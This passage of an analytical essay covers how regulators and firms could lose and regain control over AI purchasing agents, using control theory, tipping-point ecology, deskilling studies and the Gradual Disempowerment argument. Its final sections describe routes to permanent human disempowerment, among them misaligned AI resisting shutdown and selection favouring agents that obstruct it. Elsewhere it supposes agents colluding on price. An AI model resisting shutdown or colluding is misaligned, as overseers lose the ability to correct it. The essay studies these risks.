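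Growth can also level off without intervention. A regulator with a twelve-month delay cannot keep up with a four-month doubling time, but if the doubling time lengthens to 24 months, aτ drops from 2.1 to 0.35 and the regulator can catch up. By then it will face a much larger deviation, which thresholds or hysteresis may have made hard to undo. Whether growth stays slow depends on why it slowed. If the agents have become as capable as they are going to get, it may stay slow. If growth stopped because almost every firm already uses the agents, reducing their use would make room for it to grow again.

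### Acting on forecasts

A late regulator can also estimate the market's current deviation, project it τ months ahead to when the rule takes effect, and size the correction for the projected value. Kunisch and Rodrigues use such a predictor to stabilise systems that delay would otherwise destabilise. With a perfect forecast and a known delay, any k above a works, however large τ is. The limit that Ringh and colleagues cite applies to a controller that must handle a range of delays without adjustment, so it does not contradict this result.

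The projection has to include measures already under way, which are easy to forget before their effects show. Pellis and colleagues describe how European governments in early 2020 introduced successively stronger restrictions because they could not judge each set until its effects appeared in the data.

When a regulator forecasts the deviation, any error in its estimate of today's deviation grows in proportion to the deviation itself. By the time the rule takes effect, the error is e^(aτ) times as large, which is the same factor, 2^(L/T), by which the rules fall behind. If the regulator miscounts the excess contracts by 5 per cent, and they double every four months, its forecast is off by 40 per cent of today's excess after 12 months and by 320 per cent after 24. Errors in the estimated growth rate also distort the forecast. A regulator that assumed a doubling time of five months when the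 true figure was four would prepare for a 28-fold increase over 24 months and get a 64-fold one.

Better design cannot remove this amplification. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, demonstrate it with a person balancing a stick on one hand. In their linear model, the worst-case error in judging the stick's position grows by a factor of at least e^(τp), however the brain uses what it sees. Here τ is the delay between seeing and acting, typically 0.3 seconds, and p is the rate at which the stick topples. If the person watches the tip of a stick 1.5 metres long, the factor is about 2.6. A stick a quarter as long topples faster, which raises the factor to between six and seven and makes the stick much harder to balance.

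Regulators who can forecast changes can therefore revise rules somewhat less quickly, but how much less depends on the quality of their measurements. In the purchasing market, a forecast a few months ahead might be good enough to set a spending limit. For longer periods, the regulator could write a rule that adjusts automatically, such as requiring one qualified reviewer for every 200 contracts instead of a fixed number of reviewers. The regulator would then not need to forecast the number of contracts, but the rule would work only if the contracts stayed similar enough for one reviewer to handle 200 of them. The regulator also could not tell from a trend line that the agents were about to start trading favours with one another.

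### Having enough different responses

A regulator that reacts instantly can still fail if its response does not suit the problem. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, made this point precise with the law of requisite variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on the principle, explains the reasoning: if a regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different results, and at least one of them is not the result it wanted. To block every disturbance, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment. In general,

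V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the outcomes that remain. K is the variety that buffers absorb without anyone responding, as a stock of spare parts does when a delivery is late.

Suppose purchasing agents can go wrong in twelve ways that each need a different remedy, and the regulator can only warn, fine or suspend. With no buffer, at least four kinds of outcome remain, however quickly the regulator acts. Even a fine issued within the hour would not bring back a small supplier that closed last month. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. In their account, only effective variety counts for Ashby's law. The power to switch off every purchasing agent in the country therefore adds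 nothing if the regulator would never use it because shops would run out of stock.

Ashby's law also explains why annual audits are a poor fit for AI agents. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that an audit happens once, while a fleet of agents that choose their own path keeps producing new behaviour, so an audit cannot be the only form of oversight. The paper calls this an application of the law, not a proof, which is fair because nobody can list every way a market might go wrong, and the list would not stay fixed anyway. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that regulated actors learn to satisfy the categories in a rule while the harm behind it continues or grows. If the purchasing rules treated collusion on price and on delivery dates separately, agents might soon find a third term to collude on.

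The regulator can close such a gap by acquiring more responses or by reducing the variety it has to deal with, for example by making all agents use a few standard contracts. The second method tends to take fewer resources. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents inside companies, draws on the management theorist Stafford Beer, who built organisations around both methods. Beer also wanted an alarm that bypasses the layers of management and goes straight to whoever is accountable. This shortens τ in the few cases where it matters most.

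### Rules that machines enforce or write

If people are too slow and have too few responses, regulators could let machines take over part of the work. The case for this is strongest where an action cannot be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and interact with one another, and that it may be impossible to roll back actions with irreversible effects. Such actions have to be stopped before they happen, perhaps within a fraction of a second.

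The most ambitious recent proposal is AGIL, a five-layer design that Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) describe in *Governing at Machine Speed*. Software would discover which AI systems a company uses, score the risk of each interaction, and permit, modify or block it, or pass it to a person. It would also keep a tamper-evident record and recommend changes to the rules. The target for a standard decision is under 100 milliseconds. Their main argument is that a person has no time to read an alert, assess it and revoke access, because security firms have recorded attackers moving from one system to another within 27 seconds.

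The argument about speed is sound, but the evidence for the remedy is very thin. Nobody has built and tested AGIL. The paper checks it only in theory, against three past incidents, and states that empirical validation remains to be done. The 100-millisecond target comes from existing network filters, which do not have to judge whether a chatbot's answer is true. The description of the problem is also unreliable in places. The paper states at one point that firms actively monitor only 47.1 per cent of their agents, and at another that 47.1 per cent of agents lack such monitoring.

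A fast automated overseer can be worse than useless if it has too little information, though it may not need all the information to help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) applies Ashby's requirements to a language model that judges another model's output. The feedback loop scored −0.120 when the judge was given none of the constraints in the original instruction, +0.042 when it was given 63 per cent of them, and +0.048 when it was given all of them. Judging whether a text follows an instruction is, however, far easier than judging whether a market is fair, because the instruction is already written down.

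On that paper's reading of Ashby, a regulator must be given its goals from outside, including both the variables that matter and the range in which they should stay. A machine that enforces a spending limit can meet this requirement, but one that rewrites the limit whenever it predicts a better result starts to choose the range for itself. The people it serves then lose the ability to reset the goals, an ability that Chin and colleagues count among the conditions of control.

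A regulator whose software made thousands of small enforcement decisions could also lose effective control while keeping its formal authority, as the purchasing managers did. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026), a paper from the AiSuNe Foundation, which advises companies on AI, proposes a "Governance Twin" to keep people involved. This separate layer would monitor an AI system while it runs, detect drift, and let people step in before the outcome is fixed. The proposal is purely conceptual. The twin would also have to select which drift to report, which would give it the kind of agenda control that Boudreaux describes, in this case over the regulator.

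Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to interpret what the systems do, intervene and override them. The EU has postponed this requirement, along with other duties for high-risk systems.

A reasonable division would have people set the limits and machines enforce them. When an agent exceeds its budget, the fast loop could then catch it within milliseconds, and the slow loop would only have to keep pace with changes in what the budget should be. If the number of those changes also doubles every few months, the same limit on aτ applies to the slow loop as before. Software could draft the amendments, but a regulator who had to approve hundreds a day would have as little time for each as the purchasing managers have for their orders.

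## What makes a slow change impossible to undo?

If the purchasing regulator finally cut the agents' spending limit back to the €1,000 it was in March, the old market would not return, because the firms have dismissed their buyers. The regulator would have to do more, perhaps pay for new purchasing departments, and in the worst case nothing it could do would be enough.

How far an intervention would have to go to undo the change depends on what keeps the market in its new state. That could be self-reinforcing feedback, the difficulty of leaving a standard that everyone else uses, the loss of the skills needed to go back, or the power of those who prefer things as they are.

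### Two stable states

The best-studied examples of hysteresis come from ecology. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes shallow lakes that stay clear for years while farms and sewage plants add nutrients, then turn murky once the nutrients pass a critical level. Cutting the nutrients back to that level often fails to clear the water. Plants on the lake bed keep the water clear by holding down the sediment and sheltering the water fleas that eat algae. Once the plants are gone, fish eat the water fleas and stir up the mud, which makes it hard for the plants to return.

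Scheffer and colleagues capture this in one equation:

x'(t) = a − b·x + r·x^p / (x^p + h^p)

Here x is the murkiness of the water, a the inflow of nutrients and b the rate at which the lake loses them. The last term is nutrient recycling inside the lake, which rises steeply once x gets near h. With b, r and h set to 1 and p to 8, murkiness rises smoothly with the inflow until a reaches about 0.66, then jumps from about 0.8 to 1.6. If the inflow is then reduced, murkiness stays high until a falls below about 0.39. At an inflow of 0.5, murkiness can settle at either 0.5 or 1.45, depending on the lake's history.

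If r is 2 instead of 1, the return point is below zero, so even stopping the inflow would not clear the lake. Something similar happens in cloud forests. The trees collect water from passing clouds, so after loggers cut them down, the ground can be too dry for new ones to grow.

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands shows both the hysteresis and a way out of it. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues report in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (2007) that the lake's underwater plants vanished in the late 1960s, when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and came back only when it fell below 0.10. In 1979, the authorities cut the phosphorus load by about two thirds. The algae soon declined, but the water stayed murky because bream kept stirring up the bottom. Fishing then reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare, and the whole lake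 was clear from 1996, 17 years after the phosphorus cut. Ibelings and colleagues caution that field data alone cannot prove what caused the recovery.

Unlike removing nutrients, removing fish changes the state of the lake directly. Scheffer and colleagues call it "shock therapy", and Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, notes that a temporary reduction in fish is often enough. In the equation, at an inflow of 0.5, the lake returns to the clear state on its own once anything pushes x below 1. Likewise, if the purchasing market could sustain human buyers but has none, a single year of subsidised hiring might restore them permanently. If conditions had moved too far to sustain them, the firms would dismiss the buyers again as soon as the subsidy ended.

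It is uncertain how many systems behave like this. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that alternative stable states seemed easier to demonstrate in models than in the real world. Deeper lakes may respond smoothly to nutrients, and nobody has shown that a market or a government has a folded response curve like a shallow lake's.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

A system that has passed its threshold takes time to change state. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) uses simple models to show how much time is left to reverse the change. One models the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, and sets its threshold at 4°C of global warming. The circulation collapsed when warming peaked 1°C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, but it recovered when warming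 peaked 2°C above the threshold and took only 1,150 years to settle.

The condition for a safe overshoot is

χ < 16·τ² / t_e²

where t_e is the time spent beyond the threshold. χ is the size of the overshoot, as a fraction of the distance between the threshold and the level at which conditions finally settle. In this formula, τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at that final level, not a regulator's delay. If the overshoot lasts twice as long, it can be only a quarter as large.

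Suppose the purchasing market tips into full dependence if agents control more than 60 per cent of spending for too long. The regulator wants to settle at 40 per cent, where the market takes six months to recover from a small shock. If the agents' share peaks at 65 per cent, χ is 5/20, or 0.25, and the market can stay above the threshold for up to 48 months and still recover. If it peaks at 80 per cent, χ is 1 and the limit is 24 months. Freezing the share at 65 per cent would keep the limit at 48 months, but the regulator would still have to bring the share back below 60 per cent within that time.

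Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017) derived the rule in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. Just past the threshold, the old stable state is gone, but the force driving the system away is still weak, so the system lingers. It lingers for less time the further past the threshold it is. In their model of the Indian summer monsoon, the rains survived about 30 years beyond the threshold when the overshoot was small, and about 15 years when it was four times as large.

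The rule holds only if conditions change slowly and the overshoot is small. According to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024), larger overshoots leave less time than the rule suggests. Doubling a small overshoot cuts the safe time by 29 per cent, but doubling a large one can cut it by up to half. Random shocks can also tip a system before it reaches its threshold.

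A slow system can stay past its threshold longer than a fast one and still recover. In the 2021 models, an ice cap could survive centuries beyond its threshold, while the monsoon and the Amazon forest had only decades or years. This should encourage a regulator who acts late, because passing a threshold does not by itself make the change irreversible. But the regulator has to know where the threshold is, and nobody knows that for social systems.

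### Change that is too fast

A system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can follow. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) call this rate-dependent tipping and show that it can happen even if conditions cross no critical level and there are no random shocks. The review *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) describes it as a failure to keep up with a moving stable state.

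In a simple model from Ashwin and colleagues, the system is pulled towards a moving target and escapes if it falls too far behind. If the target moves at speed v and the system closes a fraction m of the gap per month, the gap grows towards v/m. The system escapes if v/m exceeds some distance R, so the highest safe speed is m·R.

In the purchasing market, the target could be a full understanding of what the agents do. Suppose the staff can check the agents properly as long as they are no more than five extensions behind, and they close a tenth of the gap each month. They can then keep up with half an extension a month. The firms made eleven in a year, so the staff would fall more than five behind after about eight months. If the firms had spread the same eleven extensions over two years, the agents would have ended up with the same authority, but the staff would never have been more than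 five behind.

A regulator that only caps the agents' authority would miss the danger of staff falling behind. Staff who fell behind could still catch up if the firms paused, unless the firms had already dismissed them for being unable to check anything.

### How much warning there is

Ideally, the regulator would detect a threshold before the system crossed it. Near a threshold like that of a shallow lake, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation. If a deviation in prices normally halves every month, the autocorrelation from one month to the next is 0.5, and a rise towards 1 would be a warning. Ritchie and colleagues use autocorrelation to estimate how long an overshoot can safely last.

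The autocorrelation signal is hard to read with as little data as regulators usually have. With 36 monthly figures and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.14, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. That range is wide enough to hide a real warning or produce a false one. Past cases can also mislead. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that researchers who examine only collapsed systems will find apparent warnings even where the collapse was due to chance.

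Some kinds of tipping give little or no such warning. A large random shock can tip a system that was nowhere near its threshold, and fast change can tip one that has no threshold. Scheffer and colleagues say that early-warning signals are difficult to obtain even in shallow lakes, because the water looks much the same until the switch. Rising autocorrelation is a reason to look more closely, but a system may still be at risk without it.

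### Path dependence

People may also stay with an arrangement because everyone else uses it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose buyers arrive in random order, half of them preferring technology A and half B. Each buyer gives their favourite 10 extra points, and gives each technology one point for every earlier buyer who chose it. The order in which early buyers happen to arrive decides which technology wins, because once one leads by more than 10 buyers, every later buyer chooses it, even those who prefer the other.

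Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout soon paid for itself. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy study was unreliable and that August Dvorak had been involved in such tests. A 1956 US government study found no advantage in retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that lock-in is a market failure only if people could have known of a better option and switched at a worthwhile cost, and that convincing examples are rare.

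In their reply, Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that the locked-in option is worse, but they don't settle how hard it is to leave. If purchasing agents save money and prices stay fair, the firms may be locked in without having lost anything they want back. The reply also depends on someone having a reason to organise the switch. For example, the owner of a better keyboard could profit from subsidising retraining. It is less clear who would profit from restoring human influence over a market, so the reply may be weaker there.

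*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) applies the idea of increasing returns to AI. In their model, organisations give tasks to whichever person or system offers the best quality for its cost, with a bonus for fitting in with what they already use. The bonus grows with use, so the leader attracts more and more tasks. This result requires a strong enough bonus, because tasks can remain divided between people and machines when it is weak. The paper gives no data.

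An irreversible loss that is unlikely in any single action becomes likely over enough actions. If each action has a small, independent chance p of causing such a loss, the probability of at least one loss in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose one purchasing contract in 100,000 puts a supplier out of business for good. At 6,400 contracts a day, that would happen about once every 16 days on average.

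### Losing the skills to go back

Firms that wanted to take purchasing back from the agents would need people who could do it. Several studies suggest that people who rely on a machine perform worse without it, but not all of the studies measure the loss of a skill.

The clearest evidence of skill loss among experts comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the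 fall.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish school pupils who practised mathematics in four sessions. Pupils who could freely ask GPT-4 did better during practice than those without access, but scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without it. Pupils whose version gave hints instead of answers did almost as well in the exam as those who had never had access. Because the pupils were learning new material, the experiment mainly shows that they failed to acquire a skill, not that they lost one.

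The evidence on navigation and flying is harder to interpret. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that drivers who used satellite navigation more had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, but they followed only a small group. In simulator studies of airline pilots, 38 to 44 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness, while the pilots' manual skills held up better. A single test cannot show how much the pilots knew before.

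Skills can also fade across a whole community. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a theoretical working paper, good decisions require both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of the particular case. People maintain the shared knowledge by learning, but they learn less when AI gives them accurate advice, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary. AI can therefore leave people better off when it is moderately accurate but worse off when it is very accurate. The shared knowledge has a critical threshold because it depends on continual human effort.

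### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, combine delegation and skill loss in a model with two quantities between 0 and 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI:

dH/dt = α·(H + ε)·(1 − H)·(1 − D) − β·H·D

dD/dt = γ·(K − H)·(1 − D)·D + δ·D²·(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β through the tasks they delegate. Learning also depends on how much they already know, except for a small term, ε = 0.01, for what training could teach someone who knows almost nothing. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability K exceeds the human's, and also through social pressure δ, because people copy one another.

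For any K below 1, the equations have two stable end states. People either keep their full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0), or lose all of it and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). An unstable fixed point lies on the border between the starting conditions that lead to each state. The point where both H and D are zero is also unstable. Once K reaches 1, only full dependence remains stable.

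Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that the AI would be unavailable. The average capability at the end fell sharply as the AI improved:

| AI capability K | Human capability H |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

One paper concludes that a critical threshold lies near 0.85. The paradox it describes takes its name from ecology, where adding food for a prey species can destabilise the whole system. In the paper, improving the AI destabilises human skill in a similar way.

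The model has no single level of AI capability at which skill must collapse, because the threshold depends heavily on where people start. With γ and δ both at 0.5, as in the paper, delegation grows whenever K + D is larger than H. The simulated people began with H at about 0.8 and D at about 0.1, so at K = 0.90, K + D is about 1.0 and delegation rises from the first step. If they had started with H at 0.95 and D at 0.02, K + D would have been 0.92, and delegation would have died out with the same AI.

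It suggests that practice helps. At K = 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305, and requiring two fifths raised it to 0.528. An AI that failed in a quarter of all steps also left people more capable than one that never failed. In a version with two skills, people could delegate one and develop the other. This helped while the AI was good at only one of them, but both skills collapsed once it was good at both.

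### Is the lost skill gone for good?

Park and colleagues claim that full dependence is almost impossible to escape. They say that recovery takes a time of around 1/(αε), and that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI. Their own first equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating altogether, D is zero and the equation becomes

dH/dt = α·(H + ε)·(1 − H)

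Integrating this from H = 0 to H = 0.5 gives

t = ln(102) / (1.01·α) ≈ 4.6/α

With ε at 0.01, 1/(αε) is 100/α, about 22 times as long as the equation gives for recovery to one half. The estimate is too long because it applies the very slow learning at the start to the whole recovery. Learning speeds up as people regain skill, since each bit of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire. At the baseline α of 0.05, recovery to one half takes about 92 steps, while Park and colleagues give 2,000 in their supplement. Elsewhere they report 77.8 steps, which matches the equation if people start with H at 0.01.

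For each of the paper's three values of α, the table compares how long full delegation takes to destroy 99 per cent of a skill with how long people need to regain half of it from nothing.

| Values from | α | β | Losing 99 per cent | Regaining half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline simulation | 0.05 | 0.03 | 154 steps | 92 steps |
| School test scores | 0.013 | 0.004 | 1,151 years | 352 years |
| Colonoscopy | 1.0 | 0.02 | 230 weeks | 4.6 weeks |

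The unit for the school scores is presumably a year, and the α for colonoscopy was set by convention rather than estimated. With the values from the school scores, both loss and recovery take centuries, so people would lose only 4 per cent of their skill after ten years of full delegation. With the baseline values, if ten years of delegation destroyed 99 per cent of a skill, recovering from the remaining 1 per cent to half of full capability would take about five years.

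Reducing ε has little effect on recovery time. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 would lengthen recovery from 4.6/α to 6.9/α. In the model, a skill is lost for good only if ε is exactly zero, meaning that there are no teachers, no manuals and no way to rediscover it. That may happen to a rare craft, but a firm that dismissed its last buyer could still hire one from elsewhere.

In this model, the loss of skill is therefore permanent mainly because people keep delegating. While D stays at 1, nobody practises or learns. People with no skill who can choose freely return to the AI because it is better than they are. Someone would have to keep them from delegating until they were good enough to prefer their own work. At K = 0.90 and with the baseline values, that takes about 140 steps. The ban could then end and people would keep the skill, unless the AI had reached K = 1 in the meantime, in which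 case they would start delegating again. A firm would be unlikely to accept such a ban while its competitors used agents, so the loss may be irreversible in practice even if people could relearn the skill.

### How well the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues estimated β from the deskilling studies, but they had only one number to fit from each, and any forgetting rate can be made to match a single decline. They treated the pupils' 17 per cent lower score as forgetting, although the comparison was with other pupils, and turned a correlation among drivers into an estimated loss of 30 per cent. Their claim that the forgetting rates differ by a factor of about 25 compares a rate per school session with a rate per month.

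Park and colleagues' broader test uses PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. Their model fits 102 scores closely with what they count as three parameters. But the equation also needs a starting value for each country, because countries such as Indonesia and Finland began with very different scores, and the count appears to omit these values. The pandemic, changes in teaching and many other factors could also have lowered scores, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't establish a cause.

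Another difficulty is that they measure K by dividing an AI model's test scores by human experts' scores, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. By that measure, AI passed the supposed threshold years ago. But a firm may delegate little to a model that passes every exam, for example because it can't hold the model liable for mistakes.

Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold or the two stable states, which follow from the form of the equations. Even the support for the rates is weak. A convincing test would take AI away from people who had relied on it for years and measure how fast they regained their skills. The colonoscopy study shows that skill can decline within months, but it does not measure how long skill takes to return.

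### Who can still decide

Skills help people regain control only if they also have a say in decisions. Moon and Boudreaux model this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a choice when all its members agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would remove that power. In a five-person purchasing committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

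The three metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. If the firm replaces two of the five members with AI agents, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is entirely human. Detecting this change requires checking who belongs to the coalitions, not just counting them.

The agents in this example gain votes, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement. In human disenfranchisement, people no longer take part in the decision, as when the committee shrinks from five people to three. In the third mechanism, agenda control, all voters keep their votes, but no coalition can choose certain options.

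The model has a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as the point at which the change becomes irreversible, and suggest monitoring how close a system is to it. A purchasing committee would reach it if one agent, alone or together with the chair, could settle every choice.

Control is concentrated when only one minimal decisive coalition remains, but it isn't necessarily lost. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict also has only one such coalition, all twelve jurors, and nobody would say the jurors had lost control. The number of coalitions therefore matters much less than who belongs to the last one and whether people outside it can replace its members.

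A small coalition can also give power back. In 1976, the parliament of Spain's dictatorship voted for a reform that led to free elections and its own replacement. Concentration becomes irreversible only if the coalition also controls the rules by which decisions are made, is unwilling to share that control, and cannot be forced to share it by outsiders. For example, an agent that makes all of a firm's purchases has complete power over purchasing, but that power is easy to revoke if the firm's owners can still switch the agent off.

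Moon and Boudreaux separately recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would depend on having kept the necessary expertise and institutions. This assessment is a better test of reversibility than the number of coalitions. A firm could carry it out by having people do all the purchasing for one week each year. If they managed, the firm would know it could still go back, and the week would also give them practice.

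## Would a gradual loss of human influence to AI be permanent?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and states by relying on AI, without any AI system seizing power, and might never recover it. A firm that has lost its purchasing skills can hire buyers from another firm. But if almost every firm, ministry and broadcaster relied on AI, there might be few skilled people left to hire, and those who wanted to train more might lack the power to do so.

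### The argument in steps

Their argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. The economy, culture and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
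4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Economy, culture and states affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.
7. Therefore humanity could suffer an effectively irreversible loss of influence, which would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived it.

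Much depends on the claim that these systems serve people because they need people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to shoppers who can pay, and most can pay because somebody needs their work. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies were also limited, because those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. Tom Davidson, a critic of the overall argument, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this last limit existed and agrees that it would no longer apply once AI had made human labour obsolete.

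The closest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that became more independent of their people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that developed while a state needed its citizens may outlast that need. Norway still needs people to run its hospitals and army, though, and no country has yet stopped needing people altogether.

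### How redistribution shifts the burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would shift the burden of protecting people to the state from the economy. Suppose households earn €60 of every €100 a country produces. AI then takes over their work, and the government taxes the AI companies to pay households the same €60. Their income has not changed, but they have lost the influence they had when the government needed their work and taxes. They now depend on government payments, which the government could threaten to cut.

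Other remedies have the same weakness. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more say over what they see and read. Giving voters more direct power over the government exposes it to whatever an AI-made culture persuades voters to believe.

People who depend on the state can have political influence. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money and still defend their pensions well at elections. But they vote alongside workers whom the state needs and who expect to draw pensions themselves, so their success is little evidence of how people would fare in a state that needs nobody's work.

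### Which steps support permanence

Most of the argument concerns whether people would lose influence. Fewer of its claims bear on whether they could get it back.

| Claim | Supports loss of influence | Supports permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Societal systems serve people partly because they need them | Yes | No |
| AI removes the need | Yes | Only if the need never returns |
| AI follows harmful incentives more effectively | Yes | No |
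| Drift in one system worsens drift in the others | Yes | Yes, because people would use one system to correct another |
| Automated police and armies can prevent effective protest | Yes | Yes, because revolt has been the last resort |
| People stop training for work they expect AI to do | Yes | Partly, because people can relearn |

The last two rows come from the detailed discussion in Kulveit and colleagues, not from their six core claims. These rows and the mutual reinforcement explain why recovery would be hard, but don't show that it would be impossible. In the abstract, Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the process "could lead to an effectively irreversible loss", while in the executive summary they describe the disempowerment as global and permanent. They also leave open where the tipping points are. The paper makes a stronger case that people would lose influence than that the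 loss would be permanent.

Some outcomes are also more plausibly permanent than others. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, so they could still fund an attempt to regain influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI systems outbid them. If people died out as a result, the loss would be irreversible.

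### Earlier versions

Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea through several earlier works, which place the point of no return differently. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes machine learning that pursues whatever people can measure, and influence-seeking patterns that come to dominate a system. Kulveit and colleagues summarise him as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, but the passage they quote ends in "sudden breakdowns". In 2021, Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies, a story he developed with Stuart Russell in 2023. In that story, people lose control when the companies trade mainly with one another and neither production nor sales gives the companies a reason to protect people.

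In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis (2024), AI-related damage builds up until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. On her account, the slow phase makes society fragile, and the collapse itself may be quick. A government that waited for the trigger would then have very little time to respond, even if it had had decades beforehand.

### Eight routes to permanence despite an off-switch

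A permanent loss of human influence would be easy to explain if AI systems refused to be switched off. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) asks how it could happen even if engineers knew how to build shutdownable AI, meaning AI that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent its shutdown. The systems in this scenario also do roughly what their principals (the people who hold the off-switch) want. Disempowerment counts as permanent once humanity can no longer meaningfully influence the state and direction of civilisation.

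| Route | What happens to the off-switch |
|---|---|
| Power concentrates in a few principals | Only a few people hold it |
| Principals hand over power voluntarily | Its holders give it up |
| Misaligned AI takes over | New systems resist it |
| The law protects AI systems | Using it becomes illegal |
| AI-driven culture changes people's values | People come to think it wrong to use |
| Shutdown costs too much | People cannot afford to use it |
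| A human veto is uncompetitive | Those who use it lose to those who don't |
| Coordination is never good enough | People would have to use it together and never agree to |

Principals might give up the switch because they believe AI systems have moral status, have grown attached to them, or fear that a hacker or a fellow board member would misuse the switch. A dictator might prefer a trusted AI to a human heir. Lawmakers might give AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, perhaps through a constitutional clause that later parliaments cannot amend. GideonF accepts that a law alone may not make the loss permanent, since people can usually change laws.

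Misaligned AI can appear on this list because GideonF assumes only that a method for building shutdownable systems exists, not that every developer uses it or that it always works. Selection could also make shutdownable agents less common. Suppose owners switch off 20 per cent of ordinary agents each month but only 10 per cent of agents that happen to obstruct shutdown, and replace the losses with copies of the survivors. The ratio of obstructive to ordinary agents then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, each month. Starting from 1 per cent of all agents, the obstructive ones would make up half after about 39 months, even if no agent wanted to survive. Owners could prevent this by testing every new generation and discarding the obstructive agents.

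The post summarises an early draft. GideonF's four mentors all helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the post extends that paper's argument but does not test it independently. GideonF thinks, with only weak confidence, that the eight routes are close to a complete list. The last three matter most here because in them people fail to use an off-switch that still works.

### When shutdown costs too much

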